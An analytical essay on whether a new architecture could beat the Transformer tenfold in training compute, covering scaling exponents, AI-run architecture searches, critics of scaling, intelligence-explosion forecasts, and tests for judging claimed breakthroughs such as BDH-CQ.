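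Patel thinks that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from it. As evidence, he cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy small improvements to its architecture that way. But developers of open models such as DeepSeek publish their architectures in detail, so good designs can spread quickly too, which weakens his argument.

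Supporters of the bet can fairly answer that the designs tested so far closely resemble the Transformer, so we can infer little from their modest gains about designs that differ more. But this only explains why the evidence is missing, and the premise still has very little direct support.

### Designs that small tests would reject

Researchers try out new designs on small models because large ones cost too much. The design with r = 1.2 would fail that test. At 10¹⁸ operations, its gain over the Transformer is (10⁻²)^0.2 = 0.4, so it looks two and a half times worse. It outperforms the Transformer only above 10²⁰ operations, and at 10²¹ its gain is still only 1.6. To detect that gain, a laboratory would have to run every candidate at 10²¹ operations, a thousand times the computation of the small test.

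Small tests also mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some methods that matter a great deal now, such as reasoning training, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

Researchers have been trying to replace attention for nine years, and the best hybrids still keep it in some of their layers. If an architecture were ten times better at every scale, they would very likely have found it by now, because it would stand out in a test that takes one modern chip about an hour, and they have run an enormous number of those. They could easily have missed a design that is better only at large scale, since such small tests would not reveal it.

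Most of the money in those years also went to work other than architecture. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, in which companies mostly made models bigger. That is starting to change. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories, founded over two years, which have together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% have anything on sale. Not all of this money pays for work on architecture, though. Thinking Machines Lab, one of the largest of these laboratories, has launched a tool for customising models.

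### AI systems as architects

Altman suggested that models are now smart enough to help with the search, and two published projects give an idea of how much they can help. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models carry out the whole search. One model proposes a design and writes the code, others run the training and fix errors, and another analyses the results to guide the next attempt. The system can also look up ideas in about 150 notes taken from 100 research papers.

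The starting point was DeltaNet, a simpler relative of the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 came out ahead. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks:

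| Design | Average accuracy | Difference from DeltaNet | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | – | 5,063 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | −0.58 | 4,959 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | +0.34 | 4,476 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | 52.01 | +0.97 | 3,426 to 4,168 (all five) |

The best design gained 0.97 percentage points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a well-known recurrent design by human researchers. But these differences are small. Gated DeltaNet, introduced as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored more than half a point below it here, so differences of that size may be noise. The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, but they trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory. The main comparison includes no Transformer with full attention.

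Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. But that count includes every design that beat a fixed baseline, so it would keep rising even if the best design stopped improving. Their analysis of where the ideas came from bears more directly on Altman's bet. A language model traced the origin of each component and attributed 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. Original ideas were more common in the failed designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports 1,773 rounds and 105 successful architectures, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent success.

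*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen copies, set up as specialists in different fields such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, took turns proposing designs. The agents started from a newer design called GDN2 and trained only 63 candidates, each with the same compute.

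The winning idea gives the model a second, simpler memory, a single vector that contributes the same background information for every query. One agent proposed the vector and others refined it. One version updated the main memory before the vector, and it predicted text better but was worse at retrieval. Another agent then reversed the order, so that the vector absorbs what it can and the main memory stores only what is left over. At 1.3 billion parameters, the result beat GDN2 in every category, including common-sense questions (54.5% against 52.7%). Its loss on Wikipedia text was 0.7% lower. Ten times the compute might lower a loss by about 9%, so this is a good but ordinary improvement. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a Transformer either.

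Neither system could have found a design whose advantage appears only at large scale. A single ASI-Arch experiment used about 10¹⁷ operations, and all 1,773 together used about 2 × 10²⁰, which is 1/500 of a single run of 10²³ operations. Better agents could choose their experiments more wisely, as the team of Astra agents may have done, but they would still need enough compute for the large runs.

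### Whether developers would switch

NVIDIA's chips and the software that runs on them have been tuned for Transformers for years. A new design lacks this tuning, which can cancel a small gain. For example, a design that needs 1.3 times fewer operations saves no time if the hardware performs those operations at a 23% lower rate. MiniMax cited immature software among its reasons for returning from hybrids to full attention.

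A design that needed a tenth of the Transformer's computation would be worth adopting even if it ran much less efficiently on current chips. At a third of the Transformer's operations per second, it would still cost less than a third as much to train, and a company that spends billions on training would pay engineers to make it run faster. Developers have already adopted hybrids and mixtures of experts, both of which needed new software. Chips can also be redesigned, though that takes years. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that NVIDIA and SSI will work together on improving NVIDIA's chips.

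Existing hardware probably does more harm earlier, while researchers are still choosing what to test. ASI-Arch stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, and Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took more than 1.2 times as long per step as GDN2. These rules are a sensible way to save money, but they also exclude slow designs that would be much better on different chips or with better software, before anyone has seen how well those designs learn.

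### A better language model, or something else

Altman compared the architecture he hopes for with the step from LSTMs to Transformers, both of which predict text. Some of the best-known critics of scaling want a system that does something other than predict text, so they aren't really hoping for the same kind of discovery.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the clearest case. Before he left the company in 2025, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which learn from video and other observations to predict the results of actions. LeCun's design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary rather than every pixel or word, so it can ignore details that don't matter. The publication Transformer reports that a robot using one version moved objects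 it had never seen before. If LeCun is right, nobody could express the gain as a multiple of a Transformer's training compute, because the two systems would have no common loss to compare.

Marcus has argued for years that scaling won't lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. He judges systems by whether they reach general intelligence, so even a language model that cost a tenth as much to train might not satisfy him. He also says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is "no longer on board" with pure scaling, but he doesn't quote Hassabis. At the start of 2025, DeepMind announced plans for large world models. That shows an interest in other approaches, but a company can pursue those while it keeps scaling language models.

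Sutskever is harder to place, because he still supports scaling but wants a better idea to apply it to. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, summarises his November 2025 interview with Patel. He expected more data, parameters and compute to keep improving models, but not to repeat the leaps of the previous decade, and he regarded the models' poor generalisation compared with people as one of their most basic problems. In July 2026 he said that SSI had research that deserved to be scaled up, and the agreement with NVIDIA should give the company ten times as much computing capacity.

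He hasn't disclosed whether that idea is an architecture. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed unconfirmed reports of a model that updates its parameters as it processes text. Today's systems forget each conversation, and such a model would address that problem. It might be a great advance but still take as much compute to train as a Transformer.

Other researchers have left large laboratories for similar reasons. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Such departures show that capable people think the search is worthwhile, but they are weak evidence about its results, because anyone raising money for a new approach has to believe in it.

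### The case that present methods suffice

Many people in the field expect language models to become far more capable without another discovery like the Transformer. Their simplest evidence is that scaling still works. An article on the sceptics in the publication Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready. Language models have often done things a year or two after critics said they never would.

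Inefficient learning may also matter less than it seems. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would never get a job, because a human life is too short and each person can do only one job at a time. Once a model learns a skill, every copy has it. If a training run costs a billion dollars and the model serves a billion sessions, training adds one dollar to the cost of each session. At that cost, a developer can use data very inefficiently and still make money.

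Much office work also consists of tasks that thousands of people do in nearly the same way, so developers can collect examples and train models on them directly. A reader who commented on Patel's essay goes further, calling the obsession with learning efficiency a mistake and comparing it to a career spent fixing one's weaknesses. The reader suggests that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research, while models built with existing technology are about to transform the economy anyway.

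A model with a better architecture would still need data to learn from. Much of what a good lawyer knows about their clients, or a good engineer about their machines, isn't written down, and a new architecture wouldn't change that. Companies get this information by using models on the job, which they can do with Transformers.

Patel accepts only part of this. He thinks many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says the laboratories plan to get around this by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers work out how to learn efficiently. Under that plan, present methods only have to be good enough to find a method capable of human-like learning.

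This is all consistent with Altman's prediction, because a much better architecture could exist even if present methods are sufficient. Steam engines, similarly, worked well enough to industrialise a country before anyone built a turbine. The optimists' case bears on how much the discovery would matter, and it gives companies a reason not to look very hard for it.

### What the answer changes in forecasts

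Forecasters usually extend a trend in capabilities or efficiency. A trend that covers the past decade already includes the Transformer's growing advantage and the tenfold gain from early reasoning training. Anyone who extends it and then adds further gains for the next big discovery counts such discoveries twice. A forecaster who is sure that no more are coming should expect the trend to slow down.

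How large a tenfold gain would seem depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. It equals six to twelve years of routine work on architecture, but perhaps only a year or two of progress in training software as a whole.

Even a great discovery might look like gradual progress from outside, because a gain that grows with scale increases only as budgets rise. The design with r = 1.2 would give its owner a gain of a factor of 2.5 at 10²² operations, 4 at 10²³ and 10 at 10²⁵. A sudden jump is more likely if a company with a very large budget finds the design, keeps it secret and goes straight to a full-sized training run.

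The answer matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips. Economists who study this idea measure the returns to research with a number, r̂. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r̂. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and more efficient software lets proportionally more of them run on the same chips. If r̂ = 2, a doubling of effort makes the software four times as efficient, so four times as many researchers are at work. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, so they finish it in half the time. If r̂ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster only if r̂ is above 1, and Epoch AI's newsletter shows published estimates both above and below 1.

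In the newsletter, Anson Ho argues that these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. They are based on software improving threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise r̂. But they also count gains from running the same few discoveries on ever larger budgets as gains from research, which makes research look more productive than it was. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely than before, though he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in one year.

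With the number of chips fixed, a gain that depends on scale stops growing. At 10²⁵ operations, the design with r = 1.2 gives a tenfold gain, and a hundredfold gain would take 10³⁰. Automated researchers who couldn't get more compute would have to make another discovery instead, and their experiments would compete for the same chips. With 10²⁶ operations, they could run a million tests at 10²⁰ or a thousand at 10²³. A very capable system might need only a thousand good guesses. They could also look for gains that don't depend on scale, or build better training data and reinforcement-learning tasks, where Ho thinks the limit may be weaker. But he asks why, if large gains of that sort are easy to find, people haven't found them already.

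## How to tell a breakthrough from incremental progress

If someone finds the architecture that Altman expects, the first public sign will probably be a company announcing a large improvement. Companies already make such announcements several times a year, so it helps to decide in advance which results would count as a breakthrough.

### A threshold

A single identifiable change can reasonably be called a breakthrough if it gives at least a tenfold compute-equivalent gain over the best current recipe, at the scale of the models companies deploy.

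Researchers who trained both LSTMs and Transformers measured a roughly tenfold gain. A tenfold gain is also hard to produce by mistake. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a twofold gain lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 7%, and a badly chosen learning rate for the baseline can produce a difference of that size. A tenfold gain lowers it by 21%, which would be obvious in a single pair of training runs.

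A new model has to be compared with the best current recipe because any new model looks good against an old recipe. The growing model that needed 20 times less compute than GPT-3 needed only 1.8 times less than an up-to-date Transformer.

Testing at the scale of deployed models is expensive, but a large company can afford it. An H200, one of NVIDIA's recent chips, sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in training and rents for about $3 an hour. At that rate, training a Transformer with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $21 million, and a design that needed a tenth of the operations would cost about $2 million if it kept the chips equally busy. A university group would more likely stop near 10²² operations, where training the Transformer costs about $21,000, and extrapolate to larger scales.

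### Several small gains that multiply to ten

Most good results are far below the threshold. *Multi-Branch Transformer* (Tong, 2026) splits the middle of the network into parallel branches, each a stack of complete Transformer layers, and merges their outputs before the final layers. The paper compares this design with a standard Transformer at four sizes, using mixture-of-experts models with matched parameters and training compute. According to the fitted curves, the standard Transformer needs up to 1.26 times as much compute in the body of the network to reach the same loss. The new design also generates up to 51% more tokens per second on one chip. It would take ten gains of 1.26 times, with no overlap between them, to reach about a tenfold improvement.

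A design that combines three or four changes, each of which halves the cost of training, is hard to classify. Whether a tenfold saving came from one idea or four matters to a forecaster, because the existing trend already consists of small gains, but it doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about the cost of training.

Engineers can test whether a new design is a breakthrough or a set of incremental improvements by adding each of its changes separately to an ordinary Transformer. If each change halves the compute needed, the design is a set of improvements to the Transformer, and competitors will copy them one at a time. If each change does little alone, and removing any one from the complete design loses most of the gain, the changes form a single invention.

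Four independent doublings in one year wouldn't be the kind of discovery Altman described, but they would still be remarkable, since architecture has improved by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.45 a year. They would suggest that the search for better architectures had become much faster, perhaps because AI systems were doing it.

### Seven tests

The easiest test is to compare the new design with a **matched baseline**, tuned just as carefully. This catches gains that come from better data, better training or a poorly tuned competitor. Chen and colleagues discuss HRM-Text, a recurrent model with a billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train and competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning benchmarks. Its developers also trained it on pairs of instructions and responses instead of raw text, so these results don't show how much the recurrence contributed.

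**Training models at several scales and fitting a scaling exponent** shows whether an advantage exists only in small models, and can reveal one that small models hide. The exponents are comparable only if they come from the same experiment. Three groups that all trained Transformers got different values. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a current Transformer, Porian and colleagues got 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different text, and Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. Someone who measured 0.154 for a new architecture and compared it with the published 0.093 could therefore report an exponent two-thirds higher even if the architecture was no better.

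Any flexible curve will fit the points used to draw it, so a stronger test is to predict the result of a larger training run in advance. Researchers publish the loss they expect, then train a model well beyond the fitted range to see whether the trend continues. They need to do the larger run for both the new design and the baseline, because otherwise the measured gain depends on an unchecked extrapolation of the baseline.

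Measuring **savings in time and money** reveals which designs do less arithmetic but leave the chips idle. Chen and colleagues timed their runs as well as counting operations, and their design's advantage grew with scale by both measures. A saving in time alone can also mislead. FlashAttention made training faster through better software, without changing the model or the number of operations.

A design can match the Transformer's loss and still fail to recall a fact mentioned 2,000 tokens earlier, because loss is an average over all tokens. Developers therefore have to test **recall, reasoning and long-context performance after full training**. Earlier tests can mislead, because later stages of training may close a gap, as they did for Olmo Hybrid in code, or expose one that short benchmarks missed.

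**Independent replication** means that another group trains the design from scratch. Rerunning the inventors' finished model can confirm that they reported its score correctly, but only retraining reveals whether that score depended on a lucky training run, leaked test questions or undisclosed data.

**Adoption by competitors** is a slow test, but it is the only one that compares a design with unpublished methods. Outsiders don't know what those methods are, so a design that beats every public baseline might still add nothing to what a leading developer already does. A company that retrains its main model with a rival's design has usually paid to compare it with its own methods. It may still have adopted the design for another reason, such as lower memory use.

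### BDH-CQ

Pathway's BDH-CQ seems at first to qualify as a breakthrough. It has 150 million parameters and solves 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solves 34.2% on its low setting, but costs about eleven times as much.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model that reads the pairs one by one into a recurrent memory, S. It then refines an internal workspace, H, many times,

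Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S),

and converts the final state into a grid. It writes no text along the way, whereas a reasoning model like Luna may write a long chain of tokens before it answers.

Pathway trained BDH-CQ only on puzzles of this kind, taken from ARC's public training set, four other public collections and the company's private examples, along with altered copies. Luna is a general-purpose model. A fair comparison would use a Transformer with 150 million parameters trained on the same puzzles, but Engdahl and colleagues don't include one.

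HRM, a "brain-inspired" network with 27 million parameters, scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI puzzles in 2025. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then replaced the network with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM's score depended far more on two other parts of the procedure than on its new architecture. One was feeding its answers back for refinement, which doubled the score between one round and eight, and the other was training on the example pairs from the test puzzles.

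BDH-CQ doesn't train on those pairs, so it can attempt a new puzzle without further training. That is an advance over HRM. But BDH-CQ also refines its answers in a loop, and a looped Transformer might perform just as well.

Small specialised models have done well on these puzzles before. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, and 20 to 34% for CompressARC, which has no pretraining. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score comes from its architecture and how much from extra computation or task-specific knowledge. BDH-CQ stands out for its cost. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model cost $1.48 and $1.76 per puzzle because they have to train on the puzzles they are trying to solve.

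The elevenfold saving over Luna is less solid. BDH-CQ takes about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an H200, which comes to $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Luna's cost is based on what OpenAI charges. It was $0.04 per puzzle on the ARC Prize leaderboard, 57 times BDH-CQ's cost, until OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026. The ratio fell to 11, although neither model had changed. Engdahl and colleagues also give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a setting that solved the same number of puzzles, 118 of 400, and don't explain why it differs from $0.0007. At the higher cost, BDH-CQ would be only three times cheaper than Luna.

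These are also costs of running the models, so they don't bear on how much compute the architecture saves in training.

The accuracy figures may not be comparable either. BDH-CQ's score is for puzzles that anyone can download, while Luna's 34.2% probably comes from the hidden set that ARC Prize uses to check commercial models. HRM's score fell from 41% to 32% on the hidden set. When ARC Prize tested HRM, which is a specialised system like BDH-CQ, it required the developers to publish their code, but Pathway keeps the details of BDH-CQ secret.

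Engdahl and colleagues give no data on scaling. They write only that early experiments confirm "Transformer-like scaling laws" between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters. Taken literally, the phrase means that the design improves with scale about as fast as the Transformer does, so any advantage over it wouldn't grow.

Their tests of what the model can do are more informative and show its weaknesses. The model applied newly defined colour codes correctly in all 96 cases. After examples with two to four bars to sort by height, it sorted six bars correctly in 29 of 36 cases but eight bars in only 1 of 24. It solved 57% of the puzzles in which a marker decided which of two rules to apply, compared with all of them in a control where the marker varied but the rule stayed the same.

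Three researchers reproduced the score, but all have ties to the paper or to Pathway, although Live Science reported that prominent researchers had independently verified the results. Two are outside researchers who co-authored the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. The third is Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 Transformer paper, whom Pathway (2026) lists among its investors and advisers. Their work makes a reporting error unlikely, but it doesn't show that another group could train such a model. Competitors also can't adopt the design while its update rules are secret.

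The puzzle result is only weak evidence about language. Engdahl and colleagues chose ARC partly because its puzzles require little factual knowledge or fluency, while predicting text well requires much of both. The result does suggest that some kinds of reasoning could take less computation if models didn't have to write out every step. The main evidence on language is a 2025 paper in which Pathway claimed that the underlying BDH design performs similarly to GPT-2-style Transformers with up to a billion parameters. Matching a design from 2019 is much less than a tenfold gain over a current one. Pathway says it still plans to build a large language model on BDH.

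### The Transformer in 2017, 2018 and 2020

The tests should at least recognise the discovery that Altman used as his yardstick. This is what an observer could have known at three dates:

| Test | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | Same translation data, unequal tuning | A retuned LSTM catches up in translation | LSTMs fall behind in long contexts |
| Several scales | Two sizes | A few sizes | A fitted scaling law |
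| Larger run predicted | No | No | GPT-3 stays close to the predicted curve |
| Time and money | Twelve hours on eight chips for the base model | Fast training | Fast training, slow writing |
| Quality | Translation and grammar | Eleven language tasks (BERT) | Many tasks, some from a few examples |
| Replication | Google releases its code | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption | None yet outside Google | OpenAI | Nearly every large developer |

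The Transformer would have missed the tenfold threshold in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" reports training costs that imply it needed about six or seven times less compute than Google's LSTM translator, and only about 3 to 6.5 times less than the convolutional network that was then the more efficient rival. A careful observer would have called it a very good translation system that took unusually little compute to train.

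The evidence in 2018 conflicted on how much of the improvement in translation came from the Transformer's design. Mia Chen and colleagues at Google took an LSTM translator and added training and design techniques that had arrived with the Transformer, such as multi-head attention. The improved LSTM scored slightly higher than the Transformer in both English–German and English–French translation. Measured against an equally tuned baseline, much of the 2017 gain in quality came from techniques that worked in either design.

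But in the same year OpenAI built its first GPT on the Transformer. When its researchers replaced the Transformer with an LSTM, the average score across their tests fell by 5.6 points. They compared the two on text much longer than a sentence, where the Transformer's direct access to earlier words helps more. An observer who relied on the translation results would have dismissed the Transformer while a competitor was adopting it.

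By 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted scaling laws to the Transformer, and OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to the predicted curve with about a hundred times more compute. This was strong evidence that larger Transformers would keep improving, but it didn't show a tenfold gain over the LSTM, because nobody had published how much compute an equally good LSTM would need. The Transformer also wasn't better at everything. That year, Google Translate used a Transformer to read each sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation, because the recurrent network ran faster.

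So the Transformer would have failed this threshold in 2017 and remained unproven in 2020, although other tests had shown by then that it was important. Gundlach and colleagues expect the same problem with any design whose gain grows with scale. They also point out that a shortage of compute makes such designs harder to discover and to exploit.

A strict threshold is useful for deciding whether to believe an announcement, but a company that used one to choose research projects would have given up on the Transformer. A better way to choose projects is to test whether the gain increases as the training budget grows. Researchers could have done this in 2017 by training the Transformer and the design it replaced at several sizes, up to the base Transformer's budget of only half a day on eight chips.

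### What public trends can show

Outsiders rarely have access to matched training runs, so they look for sudden changes in public measures of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The best score has since risen by about 14 to 16 points a year.

The date of a break in the trend isn't enough to establish its cause. The first reasoning models came out later in 2024, and developers were also spending more on data and compute, so the effect of any change in architecture would have been hard to separate out. On some tests, reasoning training alone improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

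If ten times the effective compute is worth about 8 points on the index, a single discovery that gave a tenfold gain at every scale would raise the best score by 8 points once, which is about half a year of ordinary progress. After that, the score would rise at its old rate. A lasting change in the rate would require a continuing source of improvement.

An architecture with a better exponent keeps increasing its gain over the Transformer as training budgets grow, but too slowly to explain the break. Suppose its exponent is 20% higher than the Transformer's and budgets grow fivefold a year. Its gain then grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, each year. That is about a seventh of a tenfold step on a log scale, so the index would rise by only about one extra point a year, compared with the roughly seven points added by the 2024 break.

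Benchmark scores can also jump when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company changed the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily credit the difference to a new architecture.

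### What secrecy leaves visible

A company that found a tenfold improvement would have good reason to keep the design secret. Outsiders would see only its prices and its models' speed and capabilities, all of which can change for many reasons. For example, Luna became five times cheaper in a day because OpenAI decided to charge less for it.

Speed can reveal a little more. Epoch AI, for example, inferred from response times that Claude Sonnet 5 relies less on full attention. But a saving in training compute can't be detected this way. A company could use the saving to train a better model, run more experiments or spend less, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from the effects of buying more chips or collecting better data.

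The best clue might be a model that is much more capable than others built with similar computing resources. If a company with a tenth of its rivals' chips kept matching their best models, it would have to be getting more from each operation. But it might have done so by training on its rivals' outputs, which saves compute without a new design.

Such a secret would probably come out eventually, because researchers change employers and open-model developers publish their designs. Until then, leaks can be wrong or vague, as the argument over "recurrent depth" in GPT-6 Astra showed.

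A company could prove its claim without revealing the design. It could give an outside auditor access to two training runs on the same text, one with the new architecture and one with its best Transformer, and let the auditor publish the compute and loss for each. Subquadratic has already let an outside firm time its secret attention method, so commercial secrecy doesn't rule out such a test.
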